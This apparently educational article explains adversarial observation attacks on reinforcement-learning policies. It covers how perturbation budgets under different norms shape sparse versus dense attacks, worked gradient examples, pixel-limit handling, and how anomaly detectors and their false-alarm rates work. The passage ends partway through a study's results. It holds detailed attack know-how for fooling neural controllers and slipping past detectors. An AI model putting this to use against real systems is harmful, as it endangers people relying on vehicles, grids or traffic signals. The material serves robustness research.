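# Sparse perturbation attacks on reinforcement learning policies, and how well anomaly detectors catch them

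## What does it mean to attack a policy through its observations?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn reward. Researchers have used it to train agents to play Atari games and Go, and engineers study it for driving, robot control, traffic lights and power grids. Training produces a policy, a function that maps the agent's current observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. In most recent work that function is a neural network, and a small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a large change in its output. Someone who can alter a policy's input can therefore make the agent act badly without changing its code.

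Some of these alterations are dense, changing most of the inputs, usually by a little, while others are sparse, changing only a few, usually by more. Operators can try to catch both with anomaly detectors, programs that raise an alarm when incoming data are abnormal. Whether sparse changes do more damage than dense ones, or are harder to detect, depends heavily on how one measures the size of a change and what the detector computes.

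### The loop of observation, action and reward

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, such as the true positions of all the cars around a junction. The agent receives an observation oₜ rather than the state itself. The observation is a vector of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, which the policy turns into an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a reward rₜ. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) keeps state and observation separate throughout. The distinction matters here because the attacker changes the observation but not the state.

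The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of all its rewards with later ones counted for less:

> return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. Training adjusts the network's weights until the expected return is high.

Policies come in two main forms, and a perturbed input affects them differently. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates each available action's Q-value, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the estimates are 2.1 for braking and 2.0 for coasting. The agent always brakes, but a change to the input that raises the estimate for coasting by slightly more than 0.1 makes it coast instead. If the original estimates were accurate, that mistake reduces the expected return by only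 about 0.1. To do serious harm, an attacker must cause a mistake when the wrong action is much worse than the right one, or cause a long run of small mistakes.

Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) instead train a network that outputs probabilities, from which the agent draws its action. The same sort of change might lower the probability of braking from 52% to 45%, and the damage builds up over many steps. For continuous actions such as motor torques, a PPO policy typically outputs the centre of a bell curve, which the attacker's change shifts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) note that methods built on Q-values work best with a short list of actions, while methods that train the policy directly suit continuous control.

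### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker can corrupt a policy during training, for example by poisoning the data or tampering with the rewards. An observation attack happens at run time, when the policy's weights are fixed. The attacker adds a perturbation vector δₜ to the observation oₜ, and the policy acts on oₜ + δₜ. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are wrong, the car may drive into a wall, even though the attack has not changed the real position of either.

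An altered observation affects the trajectory only if it changes the policy's action. Schott and colleagues contrast this with attacks on the environment's dynamics, such as changing the speed of surrounding vehicles. Those attacks alter what happens next whatever the agent does.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, give the formal problem. In the notation used here, the attacker chooses δ₀, δ₁, δ₂ and so on to

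> minimise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
>
> where aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ) and sₜ₊₁ follows from the true sₜ and aₜ,
>
> subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step t.

Here π is the policy, ‖δₜ‖ is the size of the perturbation in some norm, and ε is the budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that without a budget the problem is close to trivial, since the attacker could replace the observation with anything. They restrict the attacker to a set of "neighboring" states, for example those within the sensor's error. The budget applies to each step separately, so the attacker can use the full ε at every step. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) assumes such an attacker.

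Solving the problem as stated requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, and an attacker often lacks that knowledge. Barbara and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to find, at each step, the allowed δ that changes the policy's output the most, regardless of the effect on the return. The two problems can have quite different solutions, because a large change of action is sometimes harmless. Zhang and colleagues linked them by proving that the drop in expected return is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, but no two returns can differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities shift by about 1% or less.

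An attacker may also aim to make a robot break its safety constraints rather than to lower its return. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study this kind of attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, and they cite earlier findings that violations can rise with no fall in task reward. An operator who watched only the reward would miss such an attack.

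### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Consider a heating controller that reads five room thermometers. An attacker raises the first reading by 3 degrees, lowers the third by 4 and leaves the rest alone, so δ = (3, 0, −4, 0, 0).

| Measure | Definition | Value for this δ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 count | number of inputs changed | 2 |
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 norm | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
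| L-infinity norm | largest single absolute change | 4 |

Unlike the other three measures, the L0 count ignores magnitude. Doubling every change doubles the other three but leaves the count at 2, which is why mathematicians do not regard L0 as a true norm. It is also the only one of the four that measures sparsity directly.

A budget also only has meaning relative to the units of the inputs. In the heating example all five inputs are temperatures, but a robot's observation may mix metres, radians and speeds, and a sum of those depends on how they are scaled. Fan and colleagues set their L-infinity budgets in raw sensor units, so they need different budgets for each environment. They use 0.05 to 0.20 in most of their simulated robot tasks and 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator. These figures alone don't show which attack is gentler.

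Whether an attack changes only a "few" inputs also depends on the size of the observation. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reported the first such experiments on Atari policies, using networks that took four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. Changing ten inputs alters 0.04% of that observation, but half of the observation for a robot with twenty sensors.

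### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the policy's weights and mainly uses them to compute the gradient, g. This vector has one entry per input, which is the rate at which the attacker's objective changes as that input changes. The attacker uses g to choose which inputs to alter and in which direction. A black-box attacker, who does not have the weights, must either query the policy with inputs and record the outputs, or build an imitation of the policy, attack that, and hope the same perturbation works on the original.

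The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks more broadly, as attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It reserves "black-box" for attacks with minimal knowledge, often no more than the ability to send queries, and calls everything in between "gray-box". Research papers use "black-box" more loosely, so two results with that label can rest on very different assumptions. Huang and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the training environment and lacks only the random starting weights, which NIST would class as gray-box. They also test an attacker who does not know the algorithm. By contrast, Fan and colleagues' attacker never queries the victim to build the attack, and instead uses 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and practice in a matching environment.

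An attacker can know the policy without knowing its defences. NIST's white-box case includes attackers who know the defences and adapt to them, and NIST warns that defences in this field have a history of doing well against weak attackers and then failing against stronger ones. An anomaly detector's good score against perturbations designed without it in mind is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch an attacker who knows it is there.

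### What a detector does

A detector computes a score from observations, and sometimes actions, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Many scores start from residuals. If a model of normal behaviour predicts that a room will be at 20 degrees, give or take 0.5, and the thermometer reads 21.5, the residual is (21.5 − 20) / 0.5 = 3.

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases it flags, and the detection power is the share of attacked cases it flags. Suppose a test uses 1,000 clean observations and 200 attacked ones. With the threshold at 3, the detector flags 10 clean observations and 120 attacked ones, so its false-alarm rate is 1% and its power is 60%. With the threshold at 2.5, it flags 50 clean observations and 170 attacked ones, which raises the false-alarm rate to 5% and the power to 85%. Since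 the same detector can produce either result, readers can learn very little from its detection power without also knowing its false-alarm rate.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high for a controller that acts all day. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, ran a traffic-signal controller with physical sensors for 9.16 hours, or 32,389 cycles of sensing and control. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per cycle would have raised about 324 false alarms in that time, roughly 35 an hour. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per episode. If each step of a clean 100-step episode independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of clean episodes contain at least one.

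Detectors also differ in what they take as input. A detector that examines one observation at a time can catch a reading that is impossible in itself, such as a room at 60 degrees, but it will miss a false GPS position that lies on a real road two streets from the car. A detector that examines a window of time can catch that position, because the car could not have covered the distance since the previous reading, though it may need several steps of data before it can raise an alarm. Other detectors use the policy's internal features, the numbers that the hidden layers compute from the observation. A perturbation that changes the action must change some of these numbers, however faint it is in the pixels. But the changed numbers may still be ones that the network produces in a different, normal situation.

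An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it. Schott and colleagues describe detection as a way to find altered observations and skip them. This works when the agent need not act on every observation, but a car in a bend cannot skip observations for long. Li and colleagues instead reconstruct a plausible traffic state from the corrupted one. They assume a separate detector raises the alarm, and test the reconstruction without one.

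### Who could alter an observation

The attacker in the formal problem needs access as well as knowledge. To apply a fresh δₜ at every step, the attacker has to read the current observation, work out the change and deliver the altered vector before the policy acts. That implies a position inside the system, such as malicious software on a sensor or control of the data link between the sensors and the controller. Li and colleagues consider corrupted sensors, disrupted communications and partial sensor failure in traffic signal control, with the controller itself untouched. Schott and colleagues mention falsified readings that destabilise the frequency control of a power grid.

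Placing an object in the camera's view requires much less of the attacker. NIST describes an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs so that a vision system misread them. The stickers do change the physical world, but the road and the car behave as before, and the attack still works by changing what the policy observes. A sticker cannot adapt from one step to the next, and it has to work across distances, viewing angles and lighting. The perturbation is confined to the part of the image that the sticker covers, where it may be large.

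An attacker who needs physical access can usually alter a few inputs more easily than all of them, because sensors are often separate devices with separate connections, and the attacker has to break into each one. At the four-way junction that Li and colleagues use as their example, four sensors each monitor three lanes, so an attacker who compromises one sensor controls the readings for three of the twelve lanes. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which is about poisoned training data, similarly argues that not every part of a mobile robot's observation is equally open to an attacker. The robot has a camera and LiDAR (a laser range sensor), and the attacker in the study can alter only the camera image.

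One sensor can supply many inputs. An attacker who controls a camera may be able to change every pixel, and one who controls a shared data link may be able to change the whole observation, so a dense perturbation is as available to them as a sparse one. Many experiments assume this level of access. Fan and colleagues, for example, let their attacker change every coordinate of the observation. Other attackers have less access than most work on sparse attacks assumes. Someone with the policy's weights and full access to its observations can pick the few inputs to which the policy is most sensitive, but someone who has broken into a single roadside sensor can change only the inputs for the three lanes it covers.

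## How does an L1 budget differ from an L2 or L-infinity budget?

When an attacker can alter every input, the best way to distribute the change among them depends on the norm. Under an L-infinity budget, the best attack changes every input by the same small amount, while under an L1 budget it puts the whole change on the input to which the policy is most sensitive. An L2 budget favours something in between.

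### A linear approximation

All three results depend on the same simplification. The attacker's objective, J, is a number that rises as the policy's output gets worse. Huang and colleagues chose a J that rises as the policy gives less probability to the action it would otherwise favour. A tiny change in input usually doesn't change the action a DQN chooses, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the DQN's Q-values into probabilities, but only to compute the gradient.

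For a small perturbation δ of an observation with d inputs,

> J(o + δ) ≈ J(o) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for input i. The sum of the products gᵢδᵢ is the attacker's gain. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) puts the error of this approximation at the order of ε². Halving a small budget therefore halves the gain but cuts the error to about a quarter.

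There is no such guarantee for larger perturbations, but many networks are close to linear over surprisingly long distances. A network built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, is exactly linear within each of many regions of its input space. Croce and Hein (2019) use this fact in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*.

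### The best perturbation under each norm

An L-infinity budget gives each input its own allowance of ε, and using the allowance on one input takes nothing away from the others. The attacker should therefore use all of it everywhere, moving up where gᵢ is positive and down where it is negative:

> δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ), with gain ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues adapted from image classification. It is strong because many small contributions all push the same way. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most contributions would cancel, and the typical effect would be about ε‖g‖₂. For 28,224 equally sensitive inputs, that is 1/168 of the FGSM gain.

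An L2 budget charges for the square of each change, so a first small change to an input is cheap and each further one costs more. The attacker should then change every input in proportion to its sensitivity:

> δ = ε × g / ‖g‖₂, with gain ε‖g‖₂

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ is at most ‖g‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as g.

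Under an L1 budget, a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget on every input, however far the attacker has already moved it. A unit of change to input i gains |gᵢ|, so the attacker should use the whole budget on the input with the largest |gᵢ|. The total gain is then ε maxᵢ|gᵢ|, or ε‖g‖∞. If several inputs tie for the largest |gᵢ|, any division of the budget among them is equally good, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes.

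In each case the gain is the budget multiplied by the dual norm of the gradient g, which is the largest value that the sum of gᵢδᵢ can take when the perturbation δ has size 1 in the budget's norm. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule that an attack with budget ε in the Lp norm gains ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

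The best step on input i is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power q − 1. This power is 0 for L-infinity, which makes all the steps the same size, and 1 for L2. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit, so the input with the largest |gᵢ| receives a growing share of the perturbation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) uses this formula to move gradually between L2 and L-infinity attacks.

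### Why the L1 optimum sits at a corner

The set of all perturbations within a budget is called a ball, whatever its shape. With two inputs, the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes. With three inputs, they become a cube, a sphere and an octahedron.

All perturbations with the same gain lie on a straight line at right angles to g. As this line moves outwards in the direction of g, the last point of the ball it touches is the best perturbation. On the L2 disc, that point lies in the direction of g from the centre. On the L-infinity square or the L1 diamond, it is a corner, unless the line is parallel to a side, in which case all points on that side tie.

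Sparsity depends on where the corners are. At a corner of the L1 diamond, one input has changed by the full budget and the other is unchanged, whereas at a corner of the L-infinity square both inputs have changed by ε. In d dimensions, the L1 ball has 2d corners, each with a single non-zero entry, and the L-infinity ball has 2^d corners, where every entry is non-zero.

The corners also make the L1 optimum unstable. If g = (1.01, 1), the attacker should put the whole budget on the first input, and if g = (1, 1.01), on the second. The L2 optimum hardly moves between the two cases, and the L-infinity optimum doesn't move because it depends only on the signs of g.

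### A worked example with two sets of budgets

For a policy with four inputs and gradient g = (3, 1, 0.5, 0.1), the gradient's L1 norm is 4.6, its L2 norm is √10.26 ≈ 3.20, and its L-infinity norm is 3.

Comparing attacks under different norms requires deciding which budgets count as equal. Huang and colleagues considered a perturbation that changes every input by exactly ε, the L-infinity budget. With d inputs, its L2 norm is ε√d and its L1 norm is εd, and they used these as the L2 and L1 budgets. For ε = 0.1 and d = 4, the matched L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The last column of the table gives the gains if each norm has a budget of 0.1 instead.

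| Norm | Matched budget | Best perturbation | Gain | Gain if the budget is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| L2 | 0.2 | (0.187, 0.062, 0.031, 0.006) | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| L1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.30 |

The L1 attack gains the most of the three when the budgets are matched but the least when they are numerically equal, even though both columns use the same policy and gradient.

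The norms also differ in how large a budget the attacker needs to change the action. Suppose, as in the earlier driving example, that a DQN estimates 2.1 for braking and 2.0 for coasting, so the attacker must close a gap of 0.1. Let g now be the gradient of the coasting estimate minus the braking estimate. Within a linear region, the smallest sufficient budget is the gap divided by the dual norm of g, a formula that Croce and Hein use for classifiers. The budgets are 0.022 in L-infinity, 0.031 in L2 and 0.033 in L1. The L1 budget is the largest even though the L1 attack changes only one input and the L-infinity attack changes all four.

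### Why matched budgets always favour the L1 attack

The order 0.46, 0.64, 1.2 does not depend on this particular gradient. Under Huang and colleagues' matching, each ball contains the one before it.

If δ is within the L-infinity budget, no entry exceeds ε in size, so the d squared entries add up to at most dε². The L2 norm is therefore at most ε√d, which is the L2 budget. If δ is within the L2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the absolute values of its d entries add up to at most √d times its L2 norm. The L1 norm is therefore at most √d × ε√d = εd, which is the L1 budget.

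An attacker with the L1 budget can therefore make any perturbation available to an attacker with either of the other budgets. The best L1 attack is at least as good as the best L2 attack, which is at least as good as the best L-infinity attack. This doesn't depend on the linear approximation, so it holds for any objective, including the return over a whole episode.

If the budgets all equal ε, the containment reverses. A perturbation whose absolute changes sum to at most ε has an L2 norm of at most ε, and one whose L2 norm is at most ε changes no entry by more than ε. The L-infinity attacker then has the most perturbations to choose from, and the order of the gains also reverses, apart from ties.

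The policy affects the size of the L1 advantage but not its direction. In the linear model, the ratio of the matched L1 attack's gain to the L-infinity attack's gain equals the ratio of the largest gradient entry to the average one, which is 3 / 1.15 ≈ 2.6 in the example. If all the entries were equal in size, the three gains would be identical. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who use the same matching, observe that when the entries are similar in size, vulnerability grows with d at the same rate under every norm.

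The L2 attack's advantage over the L-infinity attack depends on a related quantity, the effective support, which is the squared L1 norm of the gradient divided by its squared L2 norm. It lies between 1 and d and measures roughly how many inputs the gradient is spread over, so Mehouachi and Jabari use it to measure how concentrated a gradient is. For g = (3, 1, 0.5, 0.1), it is 21.16 / 10.26 ≈ 2.1, so the gradient behaves roughly as if it were spread evenly over two inputs. The ratio of the matched gains, L2 to L-infinity, is √(d / effective support), here √(4 / 2.06) ≈ 1.4.

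Huang and colleagues reported that "given the same ε", L1 attacks reduced the performance of Atari policies most. This finding partly reflects how the budgets were matched, which gave the L1 attacker every option the other attackers had and many more. The matching doesn't fully explain the finding, because the proof covers only the best possible attacks. Huang and colleagues computed theirs from a linear approximation, which becomes less reliable as individual changes grow, so their L1 attack could have been weaker than the L-infinity one. The fact that it usually did more damage is therefore informative about these policies, but it isn't a fair comparison of sparse and dense changes.

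### What a fair match would hold equal

The L-infinity attack in the example changes four inputs by 0.1 each, and the L1 attack changes one by 0.4, so the total absolute change is the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make a sensible case for this matching rule, arguing that it keeps the typical change per pixel constant and preserves the ratio between the L2 norm of the image and that of the perturbation.

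This second defence works for changes spread evenly over the inputs but fails for sparse ones. The single change of 0.4 has an L2 norm of 0.4, double that of the even perturbation with the same total. The attacker's gain from changing only the first input depends on which quantity the comparison holds equal to that of the even perturbation:

- With the same total change, the attacker can move the first input by 0.4 and gains 1.2.
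- With the same L2 norm, the attacker can move it by 0.2 and gains 0.6.
- With the same largest change, the attacker can move it by 0.1 and gains 0.3.

The even perturbation gains 0.46. Concentrating the change looks much better, somewhat better or worse depending on the budget, and no single comparison is right for every purpose. The total change might matter to an attacker for whom each unit of change takes effort, while the largest change might matter to one who must stay within each sensor's tolerance.

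Research on image classifiers usually avoids budgets that make one ball contain another. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021) uses 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, on pixel values between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a common set of test images with 3,072 inputs each, Huang and colleagues' rule would turn an L-infinity budget of 8/255 into an L2 budget of 1.74 and an L1 budget of 96, eight times the usual 12.

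At the smaller budgets, which attack is stronger depends on how much sensitivity varies across the inputs. In the linear model, ignoring limits on pixel values, the L1 attack has a larger effect than the L-infinity attack only if the most sensitive input is at least eight times as sensitive as the average one. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) compare two simple classifiers. One uses a single strong input and withstands any L-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, but an L1 budget of 1 defeats it. The other adds up d weak inputs, and defeating it takes an L1 budget on the order of √d but an L-infinity budget on the order of only 1/√d. They also prove that, for the task in their example, no classifier can be robust to both kinds of attack.

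The choice of norm can also change how much safer one model appears than another. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with classifiers trained by supervised learning. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 7.0, the reinforcement-learning classifiers kept 55.77% accuracy and the supervised ones 5.00%. Under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255, they kept 15.76% and 13.35%, respectively. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the gradient less reliable, which harms an L2 attack more because its steps use the relative sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs.

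Researchers who study policies tend to choose the norm by convention. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes L-infinity as the common choice for images and L2 as often preferred when the observation consists of physical quantities. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) and *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) each present a method for making policies more robust, and both assume an L-infinity attacker.

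Robustness to L-infinity perturbations implies little about robustness to sparse attacks. Nie and colleagues define a policy's robust radius as the L-infinity distance to the nearest observation at which its action changes. If the radius is 0.02, an attacker who moves every pixel by 0.01 cannot change the action. But changing a single pixel from black to white has an L-infinity size of 1, so the radius doesn't rule out that this changes the action. Croce and Hein similarly found that, for normally trained image classifiers at the budgets they used, no successful L1 perturbation lay inside the L-infinity ball and no successful L-infinity perturbation lay inside the L1 ball.

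### Limits on pixel values

Real inputs have limits that we have ignored so far, so the attacker can't always change one by as much as the budget allows. For example, a pixel that ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and is currently at 0.85 can rise by only 0.15. These limits matter most for L1, because the L1 attacker wants to make the largest change to any single input.

To find the best L1 attack within the limits, the attacker ranks the inputs by |gᵢ| and pushes the most sensitive one to its limit in the harmful direction, then the next, until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein (2021) prove in *Mind the Box* that this is optimal in the linear model, because moving a unit of budget from a more sensitive input to a less sensitive one can never raise the gain. Huang and colleagues used the same rule.

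With the same g = (3, 1, 0.5, 0.1) and matched budgets, suppose the inputs are now 0.85, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The L1 attacker can move the first input by only 0.15 and uses the remaining 0.25 on the second, so the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The L2 attacker would otherwise move the first input by 0.187, so it also has to shift some of its budget to other inputs, and its gain falls from 0.64 to 0.60. The L-infinity attack fits within the limits and still gains 0.46. The L1 attack still gains the most and the L-infinity attack the least, since the same limits cut all three balls, but the L1 attack is now only about 1.5 times as strong as the L-infinity attack.

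An attacker who ignored the limits would do worse. If the attacker added 0.4 to the first input and the system cut the result off at 1, the gain would be 0.45, slightly below that of the L-infinity attack, and most of the budget would have no effect. Croce and Hein found that earlier L1 attacks on image classifiers made a subtler version of this error by handling the limits only approximately. Their corrected attack was stronger, so earlier work had overestimated how well those classifiers resist L1 perturbations.

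The L1 budget is ε times the number of inputs, so ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker can change across their full range. For an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs, ε = 0.001 gives a budget of about 28, which is enough to change 28 inputs, or 0.1% of them. With ε = 0.01, the attacker could change 1% of the inputs, about 282.

Most pixels are not at the far end of their range, so the attacker can usually alter more inputs than this. Croce and Hein calculated that, for pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a budget of 12 alters 24.7 inputs on average, slightly more than twice the budget. The same calculation gives about 57 inputs for a budget of 28. The number would be closer to 28 for game screens with large areas of black or white, provided the gradient pushes those pixels towards the opposite end.

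With the limits in place, the L1 budget allows 28 full-range changes, so the attack's advantage depends on how the average sensitivity of the 28 most sensitive inputs, rather than that of the single most sensitive one, compares with the average of all 28,224. A policy with only one extremely sensitive pixel would therefore give the attacker much less than the formula without limits suggests.

Even within the limits, these matched attacks differ greatly in size by other measures. Twenty-eight full-range changes have an L2 norm of about 5.3, roughly 32 times the matched L2 budget of 0.168. The L-infinity attack changes each pixel by 0.001, which is less than the gap of about 0.004 between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image. Huang and colleagues note that such a perturbation disappears when the image is converted to 8 bits. An attacker would therefore have to insert it after any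 such conversion, whereas a pixel changed from black to white would survive.

### Inputs in different units

Pixels share a unit and a range, but a robot's inputs often have different units. When they do, the choice of units can change which input the attacker should alter.

Suppose a robot observes a distance and a heading, and the attacker's objective rises by 3 for each metre added to the distance and by 1 for each radian added to the heading. With an L1 budget of 0.1, the attacker adds 0.1 metres to the distance and gains 0.3. If an engineer records the distance in centimetres instead, the objective rises by only 0.03 per centimetre, so the attacker uses the same budget to add 0.1 radians to the heading and gains 0.1. The change of units alters both the attacker's choice of input and the size of the gain, even though the robot and its policy behave exactly as before.

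The other norms have the same problem. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows an error of 0.1 metres in the first case and 0.1 centimetres in the second, and the gain falls from 0.4 to about 0.1.

The remedy is to divide each change by a scale sᵢ suited to that input before computing the norm. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) equivalently multiplies each change by its own weight cᵢ, which corresponds to 1/sᵢ. In scaled units, the gradient's entry for input i is sᵢgᵢ, so the L1 attacker should choose the input with the largest |sᵢgᵢ|. That choice is the same whether the engineer works in metres or centimetres, as long as the scale is converted too.

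Different reasonable choices of scale can lead the attacker to alter different inputs. If the distance normally varies by 0.05 metres around its expected value and the heading by 0.2 radians, the scaled entries are 0.15 and 0.2, and the attacker should alter the heading. If the scales are instead the full ranges, such as 10 metres and 6.3 radians, the entries are 30 and 6.3, and the attacker should alter the distance. Scaling by normal variation measures how unusual a change would look, whereas scaling by the full range measures how much of an input's range the attacker has used. Normal variation suits a study of detection because residuals use the same scale.

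For fixed units, how much an attacker gains by concentrating the budget depends on the policy. Zhang, Duan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all the inputs, the robot strayed a little but still reached the goal. When they applied the same budget mainly to the inputs that describe what is in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

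## Does an L1 budget force the change to be sparse?

An L1 budget doesn't force a change to be sparse. With a budget of 1, an attacker may change one input by 1 or a hundred inputs by 0.01 each. The best attack in the linear model is still sparse, because it sits at a corner of the L1 ball.

Unlike an L0 limit, an L1 limit does not directly restrict the number of changed inputs. Under an L1 limit, that number depends on the budget, the model and the attacker's search method. Papers on sparse attacks often treat an L0 limit, an L1 limit and a sparse outcome as the same thing.

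### Why attackers use L1 in place of L0

If the attacker's objective were exactly linear, an L0 limit would be easy to handle, because the attacker could calculate how much each input could contribute and change the ones that contribute most. In real networks, the effect of changing one input can depend on another. Suppose a policy brakes when either of two sensors detects an obstacle. Hiding the obstacle from one sensor doesn't stop the policy from braking, so an attacker who tests the sensors one at a time will never discover that hiding it from both does.

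In the worst case, an attacker looking for the smallest set of inputs to change has to examine combinations, and there are about 9 × 10³⁷ ways to choose ten inputs from the 28,224 in an Atari observation. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the smallest L0 change that fools a model is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Even an attacker who already has a successful perturbation of n inputs, and only wants to undo the unnecessary changes, has 2ⁿ choices of which to keep. Practical attacks therefore use a small set that works, without proof that it is the smallest.

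Gradients don't directly help reduce the L0 count either, because shrinking a change from 0.4 to 0.001 leaves the count the same. The count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero, while the L1 norm falls steadily as the change shrinks.

The L1 ball is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which makes it much easier to search. The set of changes allowed by an L0 limit is not convex. If the attacker may change only one of two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because it changes both inputs. The L1 ball of size 1 is the smallest convex set that contains every change of up to 1 to a single input, which is why mathematicians call L1 the convex relaxation of L0. To be convex, the ball has to include all the points between those single-input changes, and the dense changes are among those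 points.

Whether an attacker wants a point in between depends on how the objective curves. Suppose that moving the first of two inputs by t gains 3t − 2t², and moving the second by t gains 2.8t − 2t². The first input is more sensitive at the start, so an attacker using the linear model puts the whole L1 budget of 1 on it and gains 1. Splitting the budget evenly gains 1.9, because each input has diminishing returns.

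Sparsity also depends on the search method, so two attacks with the same L1 budget can produce perturbations of quite different sparsity. SLIDE, an attack by Tramèr and Boneh, changes the 1% of inputs with the largest gradient entries at each step. Croce and Hein found that steps that change very few inputs make slow progress, so their later attack, APGD-L1, starts with steps that change a fifth of all inputs and reduces that share as it runs.

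### Effective support of two equal budgets

The L0 count ignores magnitude, so it is a poor measure of how sparse a perturbation is. For example, one perturbation of a ten-input observation might change one input by 0.91 and the other nine by 0.01 each, while another changes all ten by 0.1. Both have an L0 count of 10 and an L1 norm of 1.

Effective support, which the previous section applied to gradients, separates them:

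> first: 1² / (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²) = 1 / 0.829 ≈ 1.2
>
> second: 1² / (10 × 0.1²) = 1 / 0.1 = 10

The first perturbation effectively changes one input. When k inputs change by equal amounts, the effective support is exactly k, and negligible changes to other inputs hardly affect it.

### Capping each input under a fixed L1 budget

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much an L1 attack needs large changes to individual inputs by limiting those changes. They kept the L1 budget B fixed and added a cap c on the change to any one input. They started with a cap of 1, which has no effect because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, then lowered it to 64/255, 32/255 and so on down to 2/255.

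The experiments tested three attacks on six ordinary image classifiers, for 18 settings in total. The attacks were APGD-L1, SLIDE and FMN-L1, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. There were two classifiers each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Five were convolutional networks and one was a vision transformer. The main L1 budgets were 4 for the small images and 20 for ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it changed the label of an image that the model had classified correctly.

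For each setting, Shirian and colleagues picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. The chosen caps had a median of 8/255 and a maximum of 32/255, about an eighth of the pixel range. With these caps, the attack kept a median of 97% of its uncapped success rate, while the median peak change fell by 80% and the median effective support rose by 177%.

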